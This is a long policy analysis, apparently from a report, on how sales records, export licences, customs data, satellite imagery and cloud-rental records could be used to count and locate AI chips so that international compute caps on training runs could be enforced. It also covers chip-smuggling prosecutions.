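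Huang's statement provides a rare test of the method. He said Nvidia had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are good estimates from public documents. But a Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so undercounting Blackwells by 460,000 missed about 1.15 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the 300,000 overcounted H100-generation chips leaves a net error of about 850,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times the number needed to exceed a 10^27 cap in 90 days.

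Nvidia is also the company whose figures Epoch AI is most confident in. Most of the database's 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. According to the *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data, Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate in March from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. It had inferred the earlier number from a single large project, and based the new one on figures Amazon had disclosed.

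In January Epoch AI raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's chips by 36%, although the estimated number of chips rose by only about 5%. Epoch had concluded that Google moved to newer, faster models sooner than Epoch first assumed. A factory report listing how many chips of each model left the plant would prevent errors in both the number of chips and the mix of models, and a government could require one without waiting for serial numbers.

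### Dividing the stock among owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a second database, divides the estimated total among companies. The largest owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the biggest data-centre businesses. For their Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with financial analysts' estimates of how much each one buys, which attribute about 21% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and about 8% each to Amazon and Google. It then adjusts these shares until they fit Nvidia's own statements about its largest customers.

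Epoch AI also allows for discounts. If hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than other buyers and make up half the market, each dollar buys them about 3% to 6% more chips than it would at the average price. As a check, Epoch AI compares the implied purchases of Microsoft and Meta with their reported capital spending. This works less well for Amazon and Google because both also spend heavily on chips of their own design, and Amazon's capital spending includes retail warehouses.

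CoreWeave's figures are much better, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in 2025. It disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. In 2025 it gave investors only the power figure, so Epoch AI estimated how many chips each new megawatt would support. The estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year at typical rental prices, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

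This is probably the closest that public records come to a registry entry, and it exists to protect investors. A private company with 10,000 chips does not have to publish such an account. Epoch AI had to rely on estimates of data centre capacity for xAI, which was then a private AI developer.

Google's TPUs are easier to assign to an owner. Epoch AI counts them all as Google's, which was reasonable while Google was the only buyer. But in 2026 Broadcom planned to start selling them to other companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, so counting them this way will no longer be accurate.

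None of these methods tracks individual chips. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, describes totals by owner, chip type and period. These totals are enough for the database's purpose, which is to study the balance of computing power between companies, but they would be little help to an inspector looking for a particular server.

### What the 20 million total measures

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that information gathering can trace most chips to their owners. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

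The paper's figures of 1.12 million chips out of 20.2 million are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around five million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, which fits the paper's 1.12 million.

The difference between counting chips and counting computing power will matter more as chips get faster. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s. At that ratio, a million missing H100-equivalents might be only 400,000 chips. A registry with one entry per chip would have to store each chip's model to calculate total computing power.

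"Traced" also overstates the evidence, because nobody has matched the 15.7 million chips to invoices. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding 550,000 for xAI and 852,000 for CoreWeave gives 15.7 million, so the traced chips seem to be the estimated holdings of these seven companies. Those estimates may be close to the truth.

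However, the owners of many of the 3.36 million in the "other" category are easy to identify. Tesla, for example, told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of the rest. Some of their data centres are part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", national projects outside the United States that supplied 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the category. A government could probably do better by requiring Nvidia and the server makers to hand over their customer lists.

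All of these figures are for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The accounts also lag behind shipments. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia's recognised sales, which ran to July, did not yet include any of its next generation of chips, called Rubin, although Nvidia had recently started shipping them.

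### A million H100-equivalents counted twice

In April 2026 Epoch AI found a mistake in its ownership data that shows how sensitive this kind of accounting is to errors. Epoch AI calculates the "other" category by subtracting every named owner's chips from the total sold. If Nvidia has sold 100 chips, Oracle owns 8 and the other named companies own 67, then "other" should be 25. Failing to subtract Oracle's chips would raise it to 33, and the owners would appear to hold 108 chips in total.

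According to the *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data, Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which inflated both the "other" category and the overall total by around a million H100-equivalents. The error was only about 5% of the world's stock, but that is enough chips for three clusters of 320,000 H100s, each able to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

Those three clusters didn't exist, and a regulator who trusted the data would have wasted time looking for them. An error in the other direction would be more dangerous. If an analyst credited Oracle with a million H100-equivalents that it didn't own, the remainder would be a million too small, and the regulator would overlook that many real chips.

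The remainder is the least reliable number in an account like this because it includes the errors in all the others. An error of one million H100-equivalents is 5% of the total but about 30% of the 3.36 million in the "other" category, where a violator is most likely to be. The same percentage error also matters more as the industry grows, because the number of H100-equivalents needed to break a fixed cap stays the same. A 5% error in a stock of 50 million would be 2.5 million, enough for nearly eight clusters.

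Serial numbers would have prevented this mistake, because each chip would have a single entry and the software would reject or flag a second owner. Officials would also no longer need to guess prices, discounts or the mix of models. Those guesses cause most of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's figures. Even without serial numbers, it helps to compare two totals that should agree. Epoch AI's sales database did not contain the Oracle error, and the correction brought the ownership total back into line with the sales total.

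A serial number doesn't prove that a registry entry is true. Registry software would miss an unreported sale, and a false buyer's name would pass the same checks as a real one. The law would also have to specify who must report shared property. For example, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity.

### Licences and export declarations

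Export controls already produce records that name buyers and end users. A company must apply to BIS for a licence to export a controlled AI chip from the United States to a restricted destination. The application identifies the buyer, the end user, the goods and their intended use, and BIS can ask for a signed statement from the end user. The exporter also files a declaration of the shipment's quantity, value and recipient, and must keep its records for five years.

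For the exports they cover, these documents contain much of the information a registry would need at the first sale. A licence records what the exporter may ship, and the statement records what the end user promised before the chips arrived. The documents are less useful after the sale, because neither requires regular reports on where the chips are unless BIS adds that condition.

The US rule of January 2026 on sales of H200s to China goes further than most. It lets BIS consider licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The total computing power sold to China may not exceed half of that sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised use. The exporter must also show that the sales won't reduce the supply of chips or manufacturing capacity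 available to American customers.

Officials could check the 50% limit fairly easily if Nvidia sold every chip directly to its end user. But many chips go through server makers, often abroad, so officials also need the server makers' records to know which chips ended up in America. The supply condition is even harder to check because, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the rule contains no method for judging whether an export would reduce American supply. IFP proposes two tests: whether Chinese orders use up stock that American customers would otherwise have bought, and whether they take up factory capacity that would otherwise have made comparable or better chips for those customers. It found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200 stocks at current prices would fail the first test, partly because worldwide sales of that generation had been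 low since early 2025.

Approval of a chip sale does not show that the chips have been delivered. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in late 2026, waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so training on the whole stockpile could break a 10^27 cap in about seven weeks if the chips were installed in a suitable data centre. A registry would need separate entries for the sale, shipment and arrival to show that nobody had installed them.

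Export records also omit sales within the United States, which require neither an export licence nor an export declaration. A rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 would have partly filled this gap by requiring companies to report quarterly on very large training runs and on clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, including clusters they planned to acquire within six months. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, so a cluster of 32,000, enough to break a 10^26 FLOP cap in 90 days, would have fallen below the threshold. The proposal relied on the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before BIS had issued a final rule.

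### Customs data

Customs offices record goods by product code, but the international codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and personal computers, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, an analysis of trade statistics. The published totals therefore count H100 servers together with other computers. Customs offices can also look up individual entries, which may describe the goods in more detail.

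Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes a database that combines customs records with domestic production to estimate which countries AI chips went to. By its estimate, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

That is about twice China's share in the ownership data for the end of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and they measure different things because Chinese companies can own chips abroad and foreign companies can own chips in China. The ownership figure of just over 5% also excluded smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Those chips could explain much of the gap, since a shipment that breaks American law may still pass through Chinese customs as normal.

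Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can also reveal possible smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, it would have bought around 90,000 H100s, nearly three times the number needed to break a 10^26 cap in 90 days.

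This is the same test as asking a buyer and a seller to report separately, but with countries instead of companies. It has the same weakness, because honest differences are hard to tell from dishonest ones. An importing country often records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it believes they are going. The mismatch is a good reason to examine individual shipments on that route, but it can't show who the buyer was or how many of the servers contained AI chips.

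### Chips outside the books

Nvidia's accounts are useful for estimating AI chip sales because the company is listed in the United States and most of its revenue comes from AI. Huawei is a private Chinese company with many other products and doesn't publish how many AI chips it sells, so Epoch AI has to combine estimates from outside analysts. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer with publicly traded shares, reports its total units produced and sold each year, so the main obstacle seems to be a lack of disclosure rather than a company's nationality.

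The gaps in these records are large enough to matter even for the highest caps. Of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China, only about 400,000 are Nvidia chips bought through official channels. The other 720,000 or so, mostly Huawei chips, are more than twice what it takes to exceed a 10^27 cap in 90 days. This comparison probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because it uses their rated speeds, and chips often run slower in practice. Epoch AI also groups all Chinese buyers together, so its data cannot show whether one company holds most of these chips or many companies share them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count the country's chips from every source of supply, calls that question unanswered.

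TSMC's records wouldn't settle the question either, because Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. A treaty that included China could require SMIC and Huawei to report in the same way as TSMC and Nvidia.

Old chips are a smaller gap in the records. Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin in 2022, but Nvidia started shipping the A100, the H100's predecessor, in 2020. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so about 1,000 of them could break a 10^24 cap in 90 days. The missing years hardly matter for a cap of 10^27, because a violator would need about a million A100s. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract worn-out chips. That makes little difference to a fast-growing total, but a registry would have to establish which old chips still work.

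Consumer graphics cards, which draw images in gaming computers, are harder to deal with. They do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and researchers use them for AI. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 6,557 citations in research papers for a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, up 9% in a year, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 together. Epoch AI leaves consumer cards out, and so do Koopmanschap and Barten, who don't settle whether the cards could be used to break an agreement.

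An RTX 4090's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about a sixth of an H100's, so around 1,900 of them would match the 320 H100s needed for a 90-day run at 10^24 FLOP. The real number would be higher, perhaps much higher, because the cards have less memory and exchange data more slowly. Violating a cap of 10^27 would take about two million cards, and it is hard to imagine anyone assembling that many unnoticed. With a cap of 10^24, a registry might have to cover these cards. Shops sell them without recording who owns them afterwards, so the registry would have to either track millions of gamers or rely on distributors to report unusually large orders.

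## From an owner's total to the location of a cluster

A government with good sales records could work out how many AI chips Oracle owns. To enforce a compute cap, it would also need to know where the chips are, who is using them and how many of them work together. For a small purchase, it can often infer all of this from one invoice. A university that buys a single server probably keeps it on campus, uses it for its own research and has no other servers to link it to. But for the largest purchases, one company often owns the chips while another uses them, and only the owner appears on the invoice.

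### Owner, location, user and cluster

Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is the second-largest known AI data centre by computing power, with about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Oracle owns it and OpenAI uses it. An invoice for the chips would name Oracle and perhaps give the delivery address. It wouldn't mention OpenAI, and it couldn't show whether all the chips form one cluster.

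Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same hardware owner or operator and stand within about 10 km of each other, whether or not a network joins them. Its power estimates suggest that Abilene has seven or eight buildings. If linked together, they could exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in about four weeks at 40% utilisation, while a single building would need about seven months. Oracle could also link the buildings long after the chips arrived, and it would not have to file a transfer report with the registry because no chips would have been sold or moved.

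The owner, the chips and the user can also be in different countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

| Fact | Stargate Abilene | Megaspeed | Record that could establish it |
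|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Oracle | a Singapore company | invoice, transfer report |
| Location | Texas | Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia | delivery note, the site's arrival report |
| User | OpenAI | Chinese companies | rental contract |
| Cluster | one or several, depending on the network | not public | network plans |

Sellers issue an invoice only when a chip changes owner, so a registry that officials updated only from invoices would go out of date whenever a customer's contract ended or an engineer connected two buildings.

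### How researchers find data centres

Public research has made the most progress on location. Epoch AI maintains a catalogue of large AI data centres, which it finds through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Sometimes a lead gives only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and confirmed them by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in a business park, they also came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

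From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells the two apart by the cooling equipment on or around the building, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation nearby. The generators burn diesel, so the owner normally needs a local air-quality permit, and the application may list the address, the number of generators and the number of planned buildings.

The researchers then estimate how much computing power a site has. They count the cooling units and measure the fans, which indicates how much heat the equipment can remove and therefore how much electricity the computers can use:

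power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computers ÷ power per chip, including its share of the other equipment

The first step works well. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW from its seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Estimates can still be badly wrong when researchers misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because they mistook one type of cooler for another.

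The second step is weaker because Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a site contains, so it infers them from its own estimates of what the owner was buying about three months earlier. A regulator who compared Epoch AI's site estimates with its ownership estimates would therefore partly be comparing the ownership data with itself. Computing power per megawatt also depends heavily on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 790. Satellite images are therefore much better for checking how much power an owner has declared than how many chips.

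### How much of the world's stock has an address

The catalogue has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the first version, from November 2025, which covered 13 large American sites. Those sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, or around 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten repeat the 15% but apply it to a later world total of 20.2 million, of which 2.5 million is about 12%.

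Both percentages are now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports coverage of 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. By 3 December, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and the catalogue had 96 sites.

If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the catalogue gives locations for about 23 million of them, and the other 27 million have no publicly known location. The confidence interval for that remainder runs from about 10 million to 35 million. Even 10 million would be enough for more than 30 clusters that could each exceed a 10^27 cap in 90 days.

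Nearly all of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that Epoch AI hasn't catalogued. Its catalogue prioritises the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and covers the United States best. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the world's computing power. A site just under that size could hold around 100,000 H100-equivalents, three times what a violator would need to break a 10^26 cap in 90 days.

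Some large buildings are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power, so the problem may shrink.

A government could do better than this with its own satellites, permit files and legal powers, and it could also buy data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a private model of the industry that draws on satellite images.

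Researchers can also study foreign sites for which they have no registry. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. That is roughly 75,000 H100-equivalents, enough in theory to exceed a 10^26 cap in under six weeks.

### What is visible from outside at each size

Smaller data centres are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten examine what distinguishes data centres of four sizes from their neighbours. The last column of the table adds the cap that a site of each size would exceed in about 290 days at 40% utilisation.

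| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Other places with similar cooling or power use | Cap broken in about 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | very large cooling plant | large cryptocurrency mines | 10^27 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | smelters, paper mills, hospital campuses | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 10^25 FLOP |
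| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | medium-sized commercial buildings | 10^24 FLOP |

Their argument is mostly about heat. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so 10,000 H100s need equipment that can remove about 10 MW of it. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of tall cooling towers therefore stands out.

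The owner of a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can cool it with air-cooled chillers, which are common on hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 needs only the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Even at 10,000, a satellite image is only a reason to look more closely. Three per cent of smaller buildings have cooling towers, which is a lot of buildings, although most of those towers are probably small rooftop models. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter, followed by other evidence.

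Electricity records are a useful second source because they don't depend on what the building looks like. A data centre draws a large, steady supply day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit them one by one. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000. At that level the search would also have to include ordinary businesses with steady demand, such as cold stores and telephone exchanges, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of that size. The method also needs electricity companies to help, and they have no data on a site that generates its own power.

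The evidence for the limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is thin. It comes mainly from software that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, a limit of 4,000 H100-equivalents would fit the results about as well.

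Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They write that it shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. However, their limit applies only to owners who aren't trying to hide. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, and they say they haven't investigated concealment thoroughly.

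Another reason to treat the number as temporary is that satellites and electricity meters detect power, not the calculations a cap limits, and each generation of chips does more calculations per watt. A 10 MW site with the same mix of chips as Colossus 2 would already have nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents.

### Where the records have to work alone

How much these limits matter depends on the cap. Even a one-year run that broke a 10^27 cap would need 80,000 chips and about 80 MW, eight times the detection limit, so satellite images and electricity records could probably reveal the site if the owner hadn't disguised it. Sales records would still help identify the owner, but enforcement wouldn't depend on them.

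With a cap of 10^26, whether the cluster is visible depends on how long the violator is willing to train. A 90-day run takes 32,000 chips and would be visible, but a one-year run takes 8,000, slightly below the limit. At 10^25, the numbers fall to 3,200 and 800, and the larger of those clusters would use about as much power as the largest data centre that Clymer's software missed. At 10^24, they fall to 320 and 80. Enforcing the two lower caps would therefore depend mostly on chip records, with whatever help whistleblowers and spies can give.

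Today's data centres are also a poor guide to how a violator would behave. Companies build enormous sites because it is efficient and, for now, legal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that large training runs would probably stay in a few big data centres if nobody restricted them, but that attempts to break a ban would probably be covert. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret buildings, and they add that chips are closer to the restricted activity. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that training split across many small sites is feasible at extra hardware cost, which is a reason to count each owner's total holdings rather than register only large sites.

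### How large a hidden cluster could be

Records can show the maximum size of a hidden cluster even when nobody can find it, because the cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for. For the end of 2025, Koopmanschap and Barten put this maximum at roughly a million H100-equivalents, the number they expect to remain untraced after further work. That many chips could break a 10^27 cap in about a month, so a hidden cluster within this limit could still be large enough to breach every cap proposed so far.

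A million chips is almost certainly too high an estimate for the largest hidden *site*. Such a site would need about a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as New Carlisle, the largest known AI data centre by power, and one owner would have to have collected every missing chip in the world. Physical evidence sets a tighter limit, since even 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal in one place. That limit applies to each site separately, so if several hidden sites worked together, only the records would limit their combined size.

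The bound could also be too low. The figure of one million rests on a judgement about how many chips researchers could eventually trace, and nobody has done the tracing. Any error in the estimated totals would also affect the bound, which will rise as the world's stock of chips grows unless researchers trace a larger share.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats a chip as accounted for once its owner is known. Epoch AI had attributed about 78% of the world's AI computing power to named companies at the end of 2025, yet a year later it had located only about 46%. A well-known company, or a government that had bought its chips openly, could run a forbidden project at an undeclared address. For the bound to hold, a chip must count as accounted for only when somebody has confirmed its location and is supervising its use.

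A chip missing from a registry is weak evidence of a secret cluster. Suppose a million chips are missing, and 320 of them are in a hidden cluster large enough to break a 10^24 cap in 90 days. Officials who traced missing chips at random would find one from the cluster in about every 3,000. The others would be in storerooms, in scrapyards, in servers waiting for electricity, or at small companies that never filled in the form.

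Missing chips are more informative when they have something in common, such as a seller, a delivery area or a month of purchase. If 400 chips from one distributor disappear in the same spring, somebody should visit the distributor. Sending reminder letters to the owners is probably a better first step when the 400 missing chips belong to 300 different owners.

### Rented chips

A violator may not need to own any chips. A cloud company can buy 10,000 of them, register every one correctly and rent them to a customer on another continent, who trains a forbidden model over the internet. The registry would list the correct owner and building but not the customer.

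This already matters for export controls, which have traditionally restricted the movement of goods. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, former National Security Council official Feith (2026) described Chinese companies renting chips in South-East Asia, the Middle East and even Ashburn, Virginia. Renting gives these companies computing power without the chips ever entering China. Feith said that American policy still left this gap open as of June. The Biden administration had restricted the practice in its last days, but the Trump administration undid the restriction without replacing it.

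Feith also described a related problem with the owner's name. After the administration stopped enforcing Biden's rules in May 2025, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could apparently buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although their parent companies could not. The Commerce Department issued a clarification on 31 May 2026. An invoice could correctly name a Malaysian subsidiary, but a regulator would also need the name of its ultimate parent.

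### What current US rules require

The American rules changed in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that the chips will serve certain foreign customers remotely. These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies only if a data centre provides them with a significant volume of computing power. Officials will consider each application on its merits rather than ban such rentals outright.

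*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

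At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about ten years to break a 10^26 cap, a little over a year to break a 10^25 cap and 38 days to break a 10^24 cap. The threshold would therefore suit the higher caps quite well, but a customer just below it could break the lowest cap in under six weeks.

Morrison Foerster explains that the rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers" that share resources and work as a unified whole, so operators with several sites have to know which of them count as linked. The threshold doesn't apply to a customer's total across unrelated providers. A company could rent 500 H100s from each of three cloud providers, for a total of 1,500, without any of the providers crossing the threshold.

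To comply, data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving companies in the restricted countries must identify their end users. If a data centre starts to supply significant computing power to such a company after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators that were already doing so when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

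One exemption shows how difficult it is to regulate chip use through customer records. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in online shops. These systems can run on the same chips as a training run, so establishing whether the exemption applies requires knowing what the chips are doing, not just the names of the owner and the customer.

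The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it classifies as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Depending on what they contain, these reports could become a small-scale version of the transfer reports a chip registry would need.

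All this falls well short of the customer records that a compute cap would require. The rule concerns the customer's nationality, while a cap would apply to a company from any country. The rule also applies to exports and transfers to data centres abroad, so it seems to leave out Feith's example of chips in Virginia, which an American company could buy and install without exporting anything.

Officials and lawmakers have proposed other measures for American cloud providers. Access Partnership's *US Department of Commerce issues Proposed Rulemaking on Cybersecurity and AI* (2024) describes a rule proposed in January 2024 for cloud providers and their foreign resellers, especially those involved in training large models. The rule was mainly meant to stop foreign hackers from abusing American cloud services. The House of Representatives later passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would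 extend export controls to remote access. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reports might expose some violators, but they wouldn't produce a complete list of large customers.

### The customer records a cap would need

To help enforce a compute cap, a cloud provider would have to record each large customer's name and ultimate parent, the number and type of chips rented, the start and end of the rental, and whether a fast network connected the chips. If a customer resold the computing power, it would have to keep the same records about its own customers, because the provider's records would identify only the reseller.

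The most useful total is probably the chip-hour, or one chip running for one hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, whether the customer rents 320 chips for 90 days or 80 for a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million, and a run of 10^27 takes about 700 million. Cloud providers generally charge by time, so most must already have something close to this number in their billing records.

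A regulator would then have to add up each customer's chip-hours across all providers. Companies would dislike this, because the total would reveal how much computing power their competitors were using. Epoch AI notes that the arrangements between AI developers and the owners of particular data centres are often secret. The regulator could limit the intrusion by asking only about customers above a chip-hour threshold, but a 10^24 cap would require a low threshold. The chips that CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025 produced enough chip-hours for a 10^24 run every 53 minutes. A 10^27 run would have occupied the whole fleet for 37 days, and its managers would almost certainly have noticed.

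A large total doesn't prove a violation, since a customer might use 700,000 chip-hours to answer questions from the public with a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a stricter approach called "compute accounting". The data centre logs what its chips have done, lets others verify the log, and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

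How complete the log must be depends on the cap. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Under a 10^26 cap, its operator could leave all of them unexplained, because a violation would take about 70 million. The operator would have to explain at least 68% of them under a 10^25 cap and about 97% under a 10^24 cap. Idle time makes this harder, because at the lower caps the operator would have to account for idle chips as carefully as busy ones. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

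## Shell companies and false buyers

Officials can use a chip registry to find contradictions, such as a buyer and a seller reporting different numbers of chips. But if both reports agree on the chips, the date and the buyer's name, comparing them won't reveal that the buyer is acting for somebody else. US prosecutors have described several such schemes since 2025. None involved a registry, but in each case the paperwork named a buyer or end user who could lawfully receive the chips, and it would probably have passed a simple comparison of the two sides' reports.

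A shell company exists in law but has few or no assets, staff or operations. Many are legitimate, such as those that hold a building or a patent. A front company poses as an ordinary business to hide what it does or whom it works for, though it may also do some real trade. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the official papers name someone else. If a Singapore company owns a Texas company, and one person in Shenzhen controls the Singapore company, that person is the beneficial owner of both.

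### Buyers with no use for the chips

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes charges against four people accused of using Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never took part in a property deal, according to the department. Prosecutors allege that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, of 50 H200s and of ten supercomputers containing H100s. The 400 A100s alone could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in seven or eight months.

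A second report from the seller would not have exposed this scheme, because prosecutors say the seller was part of it. One of the four defendants owned the Alabama company that supplied the chips. The indictment describes the company as a licensed distributor of Nvidia's products, according to Fortune (2025). The Justice Department's announcement doesn't explain how investigators first learned of the exports. Axelbank (2026) reported on 8 December that a Tampa man had pleaded guilty to federal export violations in a $4 million scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips. The claims against anyone who has not pleaded guilty remain allegations.

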